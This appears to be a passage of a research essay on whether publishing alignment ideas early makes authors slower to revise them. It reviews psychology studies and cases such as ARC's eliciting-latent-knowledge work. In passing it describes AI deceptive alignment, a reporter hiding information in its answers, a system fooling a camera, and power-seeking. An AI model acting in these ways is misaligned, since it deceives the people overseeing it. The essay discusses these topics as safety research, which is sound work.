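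More was at stake in the objections to chapter 2, where Shah disputed an inference from coherence arguments. These arguments hold that an agent without consistent preferences can be led into choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and some people conclude from them that advanced AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the arguments alone predict nothing useful. One commenter thought that most of the conclusion could be rescued by considering how complex the utility function would have to be. Shah answered that the next post took up the question, though with different arguments, and later added a pointer to the comments for readers who wanted more detail.

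Grace's (2021) full-length reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructed the argument Shah had criticised and defended a version of it. It appeared more than two years after the series ended, too late to affect chapter 3. Shah could still have written a new post or revised the old ones, but he could have done that even if he had published all three chapters on the same day.

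### A finished paper in five parts

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* belongs to an outwardly very similar series, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In it, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a system that is itself an optimiser, and whether such a system will pursue the objective its designers trained it on. They published the first of the five posts on 31 May 2019, and each post corresponds to a section of a paper.

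Hubinger and colleagues had almost certainly finished or nearly finished the paper before that first post. Ecosyste.ms' *mesa-optimization*, a catalogue entry for the paper's source files, dates the repository to 12 February, more than three months earlier. The introduction thanks 14 people by name for feedback on earlier versions of the series. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced on 7 June that the paper and the posts had come out that week. MIRI also quoted the introduction's original wording, in which the authors "plan to present" their analysis. Because the complete paper appeared within days, this wording more likely referred to the release schedule than to writing still in progress.

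Public comments still improved the text. Shah, one of the 14 people thanked, objected to a footnote that treated the effort of finding an optimiser as independent of how varied its environment was. An author agreed that this was too strong, and the footnote now calls the effort "relatively independent". Shah also questioned the term "algorithmic range", which seemed to mean what machine learning researchers already called model capacity. The author changed the term in the paper but kept it in the post. After another comment from Shah, the author added a footnote limiting a claim about chess to systems with reasonable computing resources.

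Shah's larger objection was harder to accommodate. He thought that large collections of learned rules of thumb might perform arbitrarily well on realistic tasks without any internal search. He also doubted that a capable system would divide neatly into an objective and the abilities that serve it, since humans don't seem to. He said that if he was right, this would undercut the series' argument. The author replied that it was a question of degree, and that search would keep improving performance in varied environments. Shah answered that this missed his point. He continued the discussion with another participant, but they didn't reach agreement.

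Changing the framework would have meant rewriting a paper due out within days. The authors may have kept the framework because they thought Shah was wrong, so their decision isn't evidence of lock-in. It does show how little influence readers have when an author releases a finished work in parts. Readers can correct terms and footnotes, but the later posts are already written.

Co-author vlad m later recommended a separate post as a companion to the series, and still largely stood by that post more than a year after it appeared. vlad m noted that it put less emphasis than the series on the mechanism of optimisation. Shah had questioned something close to that mechanism, though his objection may not have prompted the change in emphasis.

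Comments on the series fell sharply after the second post. On the Alignment Forum, the five posts have 33, 35, 6, 6 and 4 comments. The fourth is about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. The series describes this as possibly one of the largest obstacles to building safe advanced AI, yet the post drew few comments. Readers hadn't all left, since it has 39 points, more than any other post except the introduction. Perhaps they had fewer objections, or had already raised them. Either way, the invented example assumed that every post offers the same chance of correction, which is unlikely in a real series.

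### Two years of daily essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky's original Sequences were published much more like instalments. According to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, he wrote the essays between 2006 and 2009 on LessWrong and an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, and about half ended up in thematic series. He posted daily for two years, which gave him hundreds of chances to respond to readers but only a day to consider an objection before the next essay was due.

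In 2015, Rob Bensinger collected 333 of the essays in an ebook, *Rationality*, including 58 that had not belonged to a named sequence. Yudkowsky wrote a preface listing five large mistakes he had made. The biggest was failing to see that people needed ways to practise clear thinking more than they needed theory. He had also chosen impressive, abstract problems over everyday ones, and had concentrated on what people believe at the expense of what they do. He had organised the essays badly and had been too rude about ideas he considered stupid.

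He seemed comfortable admitting all this, and said that finding no mistakes would have meant he had learned nothing since 2009. But the mistakes he listed were in emphasis, organisation and manners, and he didn't use the list to withdraw any of the essays' main claims. That might be a sign of lock-in, though it is also what we would expect if the claims were right.

Comments on individual essays were also unlikely to reveal the largest mistakes. A reader could say that one essay's example was too abstract, but would have had to follow the project for months to see that it was teaching theory when people needed practice. Yudkowsky described this problem only about six years after he had finished. By then, he thought the poor organisation was the only mistake that could still be corrected. Bensinger reordered the essays and rewrote a few passages, but left most of the text, including the abstract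 examples, as it was.

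## Does publishing a view make its author slower to give it up?

Having readers might make an author reluctant to revise a post, even apart from the work of rewriting it. Psychologists have tried to measure the effect of an audience, mostly by studying undergraduates. None of the experiments closest to forum posting compares published and unpublished authors who face the same objection, but they show some of the conditions under which an audience changes how people think.

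### Before and after taking a stand

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Participants rated each policy on scales such as unfair to fair and had five minutes to write down their thoughts on each issue. Some wrote before giving ratings and others wrote afterwards.

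The researchers also varied the audience. They promised some participants anonymity and told others they would have to justify their ratings to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of the people in this second group knew nothing about their partner's politics, while others expected a consistent liberal or a consistent conservative. The written thoughts were confidential in every case, so nobody had an obvious reason to tailor them to an audience.

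Two coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. One participant called capital punishment barbaric, whatever the crime, and scored 1. Another was torn between horror at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, and scored 3. A third explained why victims and criminals would see the matter differently, then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain, and scored 5. Nobody scored 7. The coders ignore which side a person takes, so supporters and opponents of a policy can get the same score.

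| Expected audience | Average complexity, thoughts written before the rating | Average complexity, thoughts written after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A stranger with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a stranger raised the average from 1.56 to 2.05 among people who had not yet taken a position. They seem to have looked for objections in advance, which Tetlock and his colleagues call preemptive self-criticism. Among people who had already given their ratings, expecting to face a stranger lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. They engaged in defensive bolstering, which means thinking up reasons why they were right.

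Stating a view anonymously did not significantly change the complexity of participants' thoughts. But anonymous participants who rated the policies first listed more liberal thoughts, an average of 2.26 per issue compared with 1.75. Most participants were liberal, so writing down a conclusion may encourage a little bolstering even in a private notebook.

Because few people scored high on the seven-point scale, even the small drop from 1.64 to 1.39 amounts to about three-quarters of a standard deviation, judging from the published test statistics. That is a large effect for a psychology experiment. However, the experiment measured how people thought, and didn't test whether they would change their minds when given a strong counterargument. Someone who is about to defend a position can sensibly spend five minutes collecting arguments for it and still concede the point in conversation.

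The people who gave their ratings first also had no set time to think beforehand, so they resemble an author who posts a first reaction more than one who has thought about a problem for months. Tetlock and his colleagues didn't measure what happens when people think carefully, state a view and then keep thinking, as most people who write serial posts do.

Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw as evidence about behaviour. Participants had to decide whether to keep putting resources into a failing policy, and they were most likely to commit more when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Many people who post alignment ideas are looking for a grant or a first research job, so they may feel similar pressure. A researcher with a secure position risks less by admitting a mistake.

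### Writing for people whose views you know

When participants had time to think and knew their partner's politics, their ratings shifted towards that partner's views. On a scale where 7 was the most liberal, the average rating was 4.80 for people with no audience, 5.48 for those expecting a liberal and 4.36 for those expecting a conservative. People who gave their ratings first showed no significant shift.

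Regular LessWrong authors have a fair idea of what the site's readers believe, as Rohin Shah did when he described their "viewpoint X". An author may shift towards the readers' view while drafting a post, then defend that view once the post is public. This shift happens before publication, so it isn't lock-in, but it could affect which position the author gets locked into. Outsiders would also find it hard to notice, because a post that agrees with its readers attracts few objections.

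Knowing the audience didn't always make people one-sided. The mostly liberal participants who expected a conservative were about as balanced in the thoughts they listed as those who expected a stranger. Writing with a particular critic in mind might also help an author think in a balanced way, at the risk of conceding too much to that critic.

More complex thinking isn't necessarily more accurate, either. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about people from short descriptions. In one task, they estimated the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also learned irrelevant facts, such as how often Robert played tennis. Irrelevant facts tend to make people's predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their answers. Those participants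 also made more use of additional relevant facts, so they took more information into account without getting better at telling which information mattered.

An alignment author writing for forum readers could make the same mistake by trying to anticipate every comment and qualifying a sound claim until it means very little. Several researchers on LessWrong had complained about having to answer criticism that missed the point, and a cautious author might start answering such criticism before anyone makes it.

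Tetlock and Boettger also say that preemptive self-criticism tends to occur when people learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves. In an earlier experiment of Tetlock's, based on a legal case, this warning eliminated the usual tendency to give too much weight to the earliest evidence. By that standard, a forum author who decides at the start of a project to publish has an advantage over one who decides after reaching a conclusion.

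### Playing an introvert on a blog

Psychologists have also studied real online posts, though not ones that argue for a thesis. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments*, Gonzales and Hancock (2008) asked 76 students to present themselves as either introverted or extroverted while answering four questions about their lives, drawing on real experiences that fitted the role. Some typed their answers into a private document and were told that a single graduate student would analyse them later. Others posted to a public blog, starting with their name, age, major, hometown and dormitory. Everyone then privately rated their own personality on ten 11-point scales.

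On the blog, students who had played extroverts rated themselves 13.4 points more extroverted, out of a possible 110, than those who had played introverts. In the private document, they rated themselves 9.3 points less extroverted than those who had played introverts, although that difference was not statistically significant. Gonzales and Hancock concluded that people take on a self-description when they make it in public. But the reversal in the private group, which their theory doesn't predict, accounts for about two-fifths of the contrast between blog and document. They also took no personality ratings beforehand, so they could not check whether the groups started out alike.

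Students writing on the blog also used more words that express certainty, such as "always" and "absolutely", which made up 1.58% of their words, compared with 1.19% in the private documents. This difference did not explain the change in self-image, but readers of a public post might well overestimate how sure its author is.

The bloggers had given their names and the private writers had not, so either the audience or the identifying details could have caused the difference. In *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther, Liang and colleagues (2011) repeated the exercise with 212 students and left out the personal details. The private writers submitted their answers to what they believed was a program for analysing personality. Half the students in each setting then received feedback that agreed with the role they had played. The bloggers received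 it as a comment from a supposed graduate student, and the private writers received it as a result from the program. The other half received no feedback.

The table shows how much higher students who played extroverts rated their own extroversion than students who played introverts did. The figures are averages per question, on an 11-point scale.

| Experiment | Gap on the blog | Gap in private |
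|---|---|---|
| Gonzales and Hancock, no feedback | 1.34 | −0.93 |
| Walther and colleagues, no feedback | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Walther and colleagues, agreeing feedback | 0.95 | 1.20 |

Without feedback, posting to a blog produced almost no gap in the later experiment. The private gap was larger with or without feedback. Each of Walther's groups had fewer than 30 people, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.64 could easily be chance. The private writers also suspected that researchers might read their answers. Even so, these numbers don't support the idea that publicity by itself changes how people see themselves. Walther and colleagues present their results as building on the earlier finding, and their statistical tests do support a combined effect of role, setting and feedback. But when they tested which combinations best predicted the ratings, only role and feedback together were kept, and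 that combination accounted for about 4% of the variation.

Jorge Peña and Dillon Hill then ran a preregistered experiment with 228 students, who took a personality test about a week before playing an introvert or an extrovert in a virtual-reality classroom. The classroom was either empty or full of virtual students. Dolan (2020) reports in *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* that they found no shift in either setting. Peña thought that giving people feedback seemed a more reliable way to produce one. Virtual classmates may be a poor substitute for real readers, and the performance left no public record under the student's name. Still, the null result deserves considerable weight, because this is the only one of the three experiments that Dolan or the researchers describe as having both a preregistered plan and a prior personality test.

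If feedback is what matters, a post's reception could entrench its author's opinion more than the act of posting does. On a forum, karma and friendly comments arrive within hours, and they may make the author more attached to an argument that nobody has checked. But Walther's students received only feedback that agreed with them, so their results don't show how an author would respond to a mix of praise and objections.

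Rating one's own personality is also very different from making a technical claim. Most people are outgoing on some occasions and quiet on others, so recalling a few suitable occasions could change how they rate themselves for the next ten minutes. A researcher who claims that a training method will produce deceptive systems has reasons for the claim, and someone could show that those reasons are bad. Researchers also choose their positions, while the students were assigned theirs. That choice and a year of work might make a researcher more attached to a position than any student was to being an introvert. But researchers usually know they are supposed to change their minds in response to evidence, and the students were given no evidence to consider.

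### Colleagues and strangers

A forum post may reach thousands of strangers and a dozen people whose opinion the author cares about. In *Self-effects and public commitment on social media*, Lew and Flanagin (2024) tried to separate the two audiences. In their first study, 163 students photographed something they were doing alone, then either posted the photographs on social media or prepared a post and kept it private. In the second, 440 American Instagram users recalled a photograph they had already shared or kept to themselves. Participants in both studies reported how vividly they remembered the activity and how committed they felt to the self-image their photographs presented.

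Posting publicly did not directly make people feel more committed. But people who had posted were more likely to think that family and close friends knew about the photographs, and those who thought so felt more committed. Lew and Flanagin found this indirect effect in an unplanned analysis of the first study, then found it again in the second. The measured effect on memory was very small, about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The second study surveyed people about photographs they had already decided whether to share, so they may have shared the ones they already felt strongly about.

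If the same pattern holds for ideas, an author could feel committed after showing a draft only to three respected colleagues. Posting it to a much larger audience under a pseudonym that no colleague recognises might leave the author feeling less committed. Nobody in these studies was defending an argument, so this is only a plausible extension of the result.

Lew and Flanagin also expected posts that disappear after a day to commit people less than permanent posts do, but found no sign of this in either study. They suggested that people may feel bound by what they say online for the same reason they feel bound by what they say face to face, which usually isn't recorded either. A quick take may therefore not be easier for its author to disown just because it is informal.

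### How far psychologists change their minds

Knowing how readily scientists change their minds about findings in general helps in judging whether publication makes authors stubborn. In *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) asked psychologists about published findings that large teams were about to retest. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivially small. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the new results and estimated both again. The analysis covered 1,096 people, all graduate students or more senior.

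McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who starts from the same beliefs, trusts the replication and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should change those beliefs. In one of his examples, a psychologist estimates an effect size of 0.25 and is 85% confident that the effect is more than trivial, meaning larger than 0.1. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.145. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05.

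The ideal reasoner weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. Her original guess gets a weight of about 48 and the replication gets 400. The new best estimate is (48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / 448, or about 0.07, with a standard deviation of 1/√448, or about 0.047. Her confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should therefore drop from 85% to about 27%.

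When the evidence should have lowered their confidence, the psychologists' average fell from 63% to 28%, whereas the ideal reasoner would have ended at 5%. When it should have raised their confidence, their average rose from 68% to 80%, whereas the ideal reasoner would have reached 97%. They moved in the right direction both times, covering about 60% of the ideal drop and 40% of the ideal rise.

Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because a psychologist who doubts that a replication was a fair test should not fully trust it. But those who gave the replication the highest possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original still stopped at 17%, compared with 4% in the model. The model also relies on people's uncertainty following a bell curve, so its exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

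The psychologists changed their estimates too little even though they had given the original ones in a confidential survey and were presumably judging mostly other people's work. The average psychologist went from 63% confidence to 28% without having defended the finding in public. If an alignment author's confidence falls by the same amount after a strong objection, the confidence that remains may therefore not be due to lock-in.

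McDiarmid found little sign that pride or preference was responsible. Psychologists did not judge a replication's methods noticeably more harshly after seeing an unwelcome result. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence more than others, probably because they had started out more confident. Among people who started equally confident, those who were one point more personally invested on a five-point scale ended up only about 2 percentage points more confident. Expertise in motivated reasoning made no difference. People who scored higher on intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, updated slightly more.

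Some participants had also predicted how they would react to possible results. When the results should have lowered their confidence, they predicted it would fall to about 31%, and it fell slightly further. When the results should have raised it, they predicted 70% and reached 80%. They evidently changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted. However, replication results are unusually clear evidence. An objection to a conceptual argument about AI seldom comes with a sample size and a standard error, so an author can explain it away much more easily.

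### Doubts that stay private

Researchers may also give up a view without saying so. The Loss-of-Confidence Project, run by Julia Rohrer and other psychologists, invited researchers to write public statements about their own findings that they no longer trusted. The organisers wanted cases where the researchers took responsibility for the problem, and they received 13 statements. In one, Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann withdrew a claim that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as Kaiser were more likely to be managers. Another researcher had reanalysed an expanded version of their data, taking better account of how common each name was, and the effect had disappeared. Silberzahn and Uhlmann then co-wrote a commentary reporting the new result.

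The project also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their experience counted. Only 17% of the reported losses of confidence were on the public record. The sample was not representative, and scientists who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more likely to respond.

Those who had kept quiet could give more than one reason. Most (68%) were not sure enough of their doubts, and 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to be worth correcting. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, a quarter said they had no suitable place to publish a correction, and 24% worried about how other people would see it. Fear of embarrassment was therefore one of the less common reasons, though people may be reluctant to admit it even in an anonymous survey.

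These scientists had published a view and then privately abandoned it, so they were not locked in, though their publications would have suggested they were. The survey can't count researchers who should have lost confidence but never did, so it gives no estimate of how common lock-in is. It does show that the lack of a public reversal is weak evidence of lock-in.

Rohrer (2021) suggests that the fixed form of a journal article may discourage self-correction, and that articles with successive versions might work better. Forum authors can already do something similar by editing a post, adding a note at the top or commenting that they have changed their mind, and many have no co-author to consult. A comment expressing vague doubts is also acceptable, so they don't need to be certain. An author who keeps quiet on a forum has fewer practical excuses than the scientists in the survey, but is probably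 at least as likely to believe that nobody cares about an old post.

### A rough size for the effect

Any estimate for forum authors has to rely on research about other subjects. In the experiment by Walther and colleagues, the effects on self-image had correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The final estimates of the psychologists in McDiarmid's study had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so a similar effect on them would be 5 to 10 points. With an effect of that size, a psychologist whose estimate would otherwise have dropped from 63% to 28% would drop only to between 33% and 38% after publicly defending the finding.

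This calculation assumes that publishing a claim affects belief in it about as much as playing a role and hearing agreement affects self-image, which nobody has tested. However, McDiarmid's results on personal investment suggest an effect of similar size. Among people who started equally confident, those with a strong preference for a finding differed by about 4 points from those with no preference. Both figures are much smaller than the 23 points by which the average psychologist fell short of the ideal reasoner. Publishing a view therefore probably makes most forum authors modestly more reluctant to give it up than they would have been anyway.

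The true effect could be zero, given what Peña and Hill found and how little difference the blog made in Walther's experiment. It could also be well above 10 points for some people. An author whose next grant depends on an idea that their closest colleagues have praised is under several of these pressures at once, and no experiment has combined them. Small effects might also add up over a long series of posts if each one brings more approval, but the experiments all measured people after a single occasion.

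Timing seems to matter more than publicity. In the experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, expecting a stranger as an audience raised complexity by 0.49 points before people took a stand and lowered it by 0.25 points afterwards. Averaged over both orders, the increase was only 0.12 points. Authors who have not yet reached a conclusion may therefore think better if they expect to publish. Posting the question and the considerations on each side should preserve some of that benefit, whereas posting a confident answer on the first day is likely to lose it.

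The author of a series can take a firm position in part 2 and still be undecided about part 5. But if part 5 makes sense only when part 2 is right, questioning part 5 means questioning something the author has already defended in public. The more the parts depend on one another, the fewer questions the author can consider without a published position to defend.

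## What happened to alignment ideas that were posted early?

Most of those experiments measured people only once, but alignment researchers have worked with some of their published ideas for years. Their posts show how unfinished an idea was when it appeared, how soon serious criticism came and what the author changed. Some also show whether an argument or new evidence caused the change.

### A diamond and two reporters

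In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano had founded that year, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Eliciting latent knowledge, usually shortened to ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has worked out but that people can't see for themselves.

The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions, and people approve the actions if the forecast looks good. The forecast would look just as good for a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor presumably has to represent the trick somewhere to forecast that video correctly, so ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state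 to report whether the diamond was still there.

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would give those same answers. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video fools people, which never happens in the training examples. If the people labelling the examples make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

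ARC looked for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce the wrong reporter. The situation only has to be possible, because ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case. When ARC published, the builder had lost every round, so there was still no solution. But ARC had worked out the question carefully, and at least four people had commented on it before publication.

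### Paying for proposals

ARC announced its report in *ARC's first technical report* and invited questions "no matter how basic or confused". Technical exchanges followed within weeks. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, posted on 31 December, Christiano restated proposals from four other people, including Rohin Shah, and gave one or two situations that he thought would break each proposal.

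ARC then offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples it had listed, so that breaking it would require a new counterexample. The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* allowed entrants to email a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track. ARC judged that existing counterexamples covered two outlines that one entrant called "hand-wavy", and the entrant then posted them in the comments so that ARC could explain why in public.

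ARC received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*) and 197 proposals by the end. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all (*ELK prize results*). The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more similar to each other than it had expected.

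Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to enforce continuity by penalising sudden jumps in a reporter's answers. In a series of imagined thefts, a thief raises a false picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. What happens to the diamond barely changes from one theft to the next, so an honest reporter's answers should barely change either. A human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe" once the picture went up too fast to see. ARC replied that the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change with a huge effect. In that case, the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

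Another popular idea was to reward the reporter if a second AI could use its answers. ARC first objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Some entrants dealt with this by restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers. ARC then pointed out that a reporter could still hide information in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

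These objections came quickly and bore directly on whether the ideas worked, but most were ARC's criticisms of solutions it had asked outsiders to propose. ARC also paid for new counterexamples, but few people had reason to spend the weeks of the contest asking whether proposing solutions and looking for counterexamples was the right approach. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, so correcting ARC was never its main purpose.

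Criticism of the whole approach took longer to appear. Many readers wondered how a solution to ELK would fit into a larger plan for alignment, and whether ELK was the hard part. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed the second question in posts seven and nine months after the report.

ARC also made a mistake that an entrant corrected. After the results came out, the entrant complained that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. Several replies later, the ARC researcher realised they had been discussing a different submission by the same person. The researcher agreed that the entrant's actual proposal looked more promising than the versions ARC had broken, and tentatively raised a new objection.

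David Dalrymple, who had won an early prize, gave a rare estimate of how much a public comment had helped. In the discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he wrote that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds across every possible order of joining. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first and half the value if it comes second, which averages to a quarter.

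### What ARC kept and what it dropped

Under the contest results, an ARC researcher wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a basic obstacle. The researcher guessed there was about a one in three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case.

Later in 2022, ARC described a new approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It would find an explanation of why the predictor normally forecasts that the diamond will be visible, such as light reflecting off the same stable object. For each new plan, it would check whether that explanation still accounted for the forecast. If a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the explanation would fail even though the picture stayed the same. ARC called the post informal and unpolished, and said it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

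ARC was leaning toward this change before it had read most of the contest entries, so the contest probably wasn't the main cause. In the rules, ARC had told entrants that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that a solution would have to examine the model's internal structure. The counterexamples probably did matter, but ARC had written most of them itself.

ARC had no solution by the end of 2022, the date in its original forecast. It had identified a concept it needed but could not define, which arguably helped it understand why the problem was hard.

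ARC kept criticising its own plan in public. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether they apply to a particular case. It thought the plan was most likely to fail at finding the explanations, because it had no simple reason to think this was feasible. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* described a possible counterexample to the approach, in which a model produces the same behaviour in two ways that nobody can efficiently tell apart.

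Outside criticism of similar depth seems to have arrived about two years later. In October 2024, ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, with a diagram that placed "heuristic explanations" at the root of the agenda. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician working on interpretability, thought the research was useful but saw no evidence that it belonged at the root. Vaintrob compared the diagram to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules.

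Jacob Hilton of ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda since ARC started working on heuristic explanations, and said such thoughtful outside feedback was "very rare". He conceded that the reply did not fully answer Vaintrob's central concern. He also thought ARC had concentrated too much on one very specific kind of explanation, but said its research had already been broadening, so the criticism may have confirmed a change already under way.

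Few people who post rough ideas can expect better feedback than ARC got. ARC published a detailed agenda, paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for responses to part of it, and answered questions in public, but it still waited about two years for what it considered the best critique of the next part.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, later raised a more technical problem in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Training can produce a capable model because it favours simple solutions that fit the data. But a method for finding explanations must also explain any scheming by the model, even scheming that doesn't affect its training performance, without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. Matolcsi could not see how ARC would achieve this.

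By 2026, ARC was working on what it calls the matching sampling principle. A neural network's average output can be estimated by running the network on many random inputs or by calculating an estimate from its weights. According to the principle, for any network design, there is a calculation that does at least as well on average as random sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher there, describes such a method for one simple type of network. It also describes the 2022 idea of checking for the "normal" explanation as mostly "on the back burner", because nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

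Christiano, who had left ARC, returned in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the current plan bets on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the phenomenon itself. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

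Over five years, ARC dropped several methods but kept its aim of understanding what a model has worked out internally. Arguments prompted much of this change, as one would expect of a theory group that rejects a strategy after a single counterexample. Keeping the same aim after each failed method could be a sign of lock-in, but a researcher who gives his own plan a 10% chance of success is not obviously overconfident. He is working on it because he thinks success would matter enormously and few people are trying.

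### An interim report that others took up

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, labeled as an interim research report, which signaled that the results were preliminary. They said they were sharing their observations quickly so that others could start using the method.

They started from superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to undo this. It rebuilds the first network's activations x as x̂, a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where f lists how strongly the autoencoder uses each direction. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using too many directions at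 once. The method recovered the true features from artificial data in which those features were already known, but the researchers had only incomplete observations from a small language model.

Other researchers soon filled that gap. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues reported in 2023 that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in language models, and Anthropic published similar results within weeks. Many interpretability researchers then worked on improving the method.

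In a 2024 exchange with Vaintrob, Hilton said that interpretability had so far done very little to beat simpler methods at useful tasks. Vaintrob thought this was too demanding a test of the field's value, since by the same standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops. A third participant argued that sparse autoencoders had shown only that some directions roughly match human concepts, which did not support any very specific theory of how large models work. This participant also thought the idea that neurons represent single things seemed worse than the default assumption that networks are hard to take apart. Vaintrob largely agreed, but was surprised that the idea had any validity at all.

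In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. In response, the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The interim report, written by other researchers, had come out more than two years earlier.

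Publishing early clearly sped up the spread of the method here, but it is harder to say whether it sped up correction. The decisive test was a comparison with a strong, simple method on a practical task, which a reader could have proposed in the first week. But a community that adopts a promising technique quickly can spend two years refining it before someone publishes a disappointing comparison. None of this suggests that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had committed to the method prematurely. They had made a modest claim about artificial data, which still holds.

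### Authors who corrected themselves

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, posted *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training* in May 2022. The team had trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then paid contractors to find injuries it missed and trained it on those too. Afterwards, the contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure: 26 minutes instead of 13 with a special tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it.

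Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood said it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Even random sampling turned up failures, and the extra training had not made them rarer. The team also added a note to the original post saying the post's tone had been too positive for such weak results. Redwood had posted a completed experiment, so this case is better evidence about premature conclusions than about unfinished ideas. Follow-up results and hindsight led to the correction, and the measured times did not need correcting.

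Alex Turner changed his mind about what his theorems on power-seeking could be used for. In posts from 2019 and in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a 2021 conference paper with several colleagues, he studied when the best way to earn reward involves keeping options open. For example, a maze might have one exit to the left and three to the right. If each exit's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best exit is on the right three-quarters of the time, so an agent that maximises reward will usually turn right. The theorems extend this reasoning to many more environments, and many people took them as support for the worry that advanced AI would seek power.

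Turner later argued that they gave little such support. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he wrote that reward is a signal that strengthens some of a system's tendencies during training, and that the trained system need not have reward as a goal. If so, a theorem about agents that maximise reward perfectly may have little bearing on the systems that training produces. By 2023, he had written that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the earlier paper so that it would stop misleading people about this. He had moved on to shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, and he and colleagues had recorded some of its predictions in advance.

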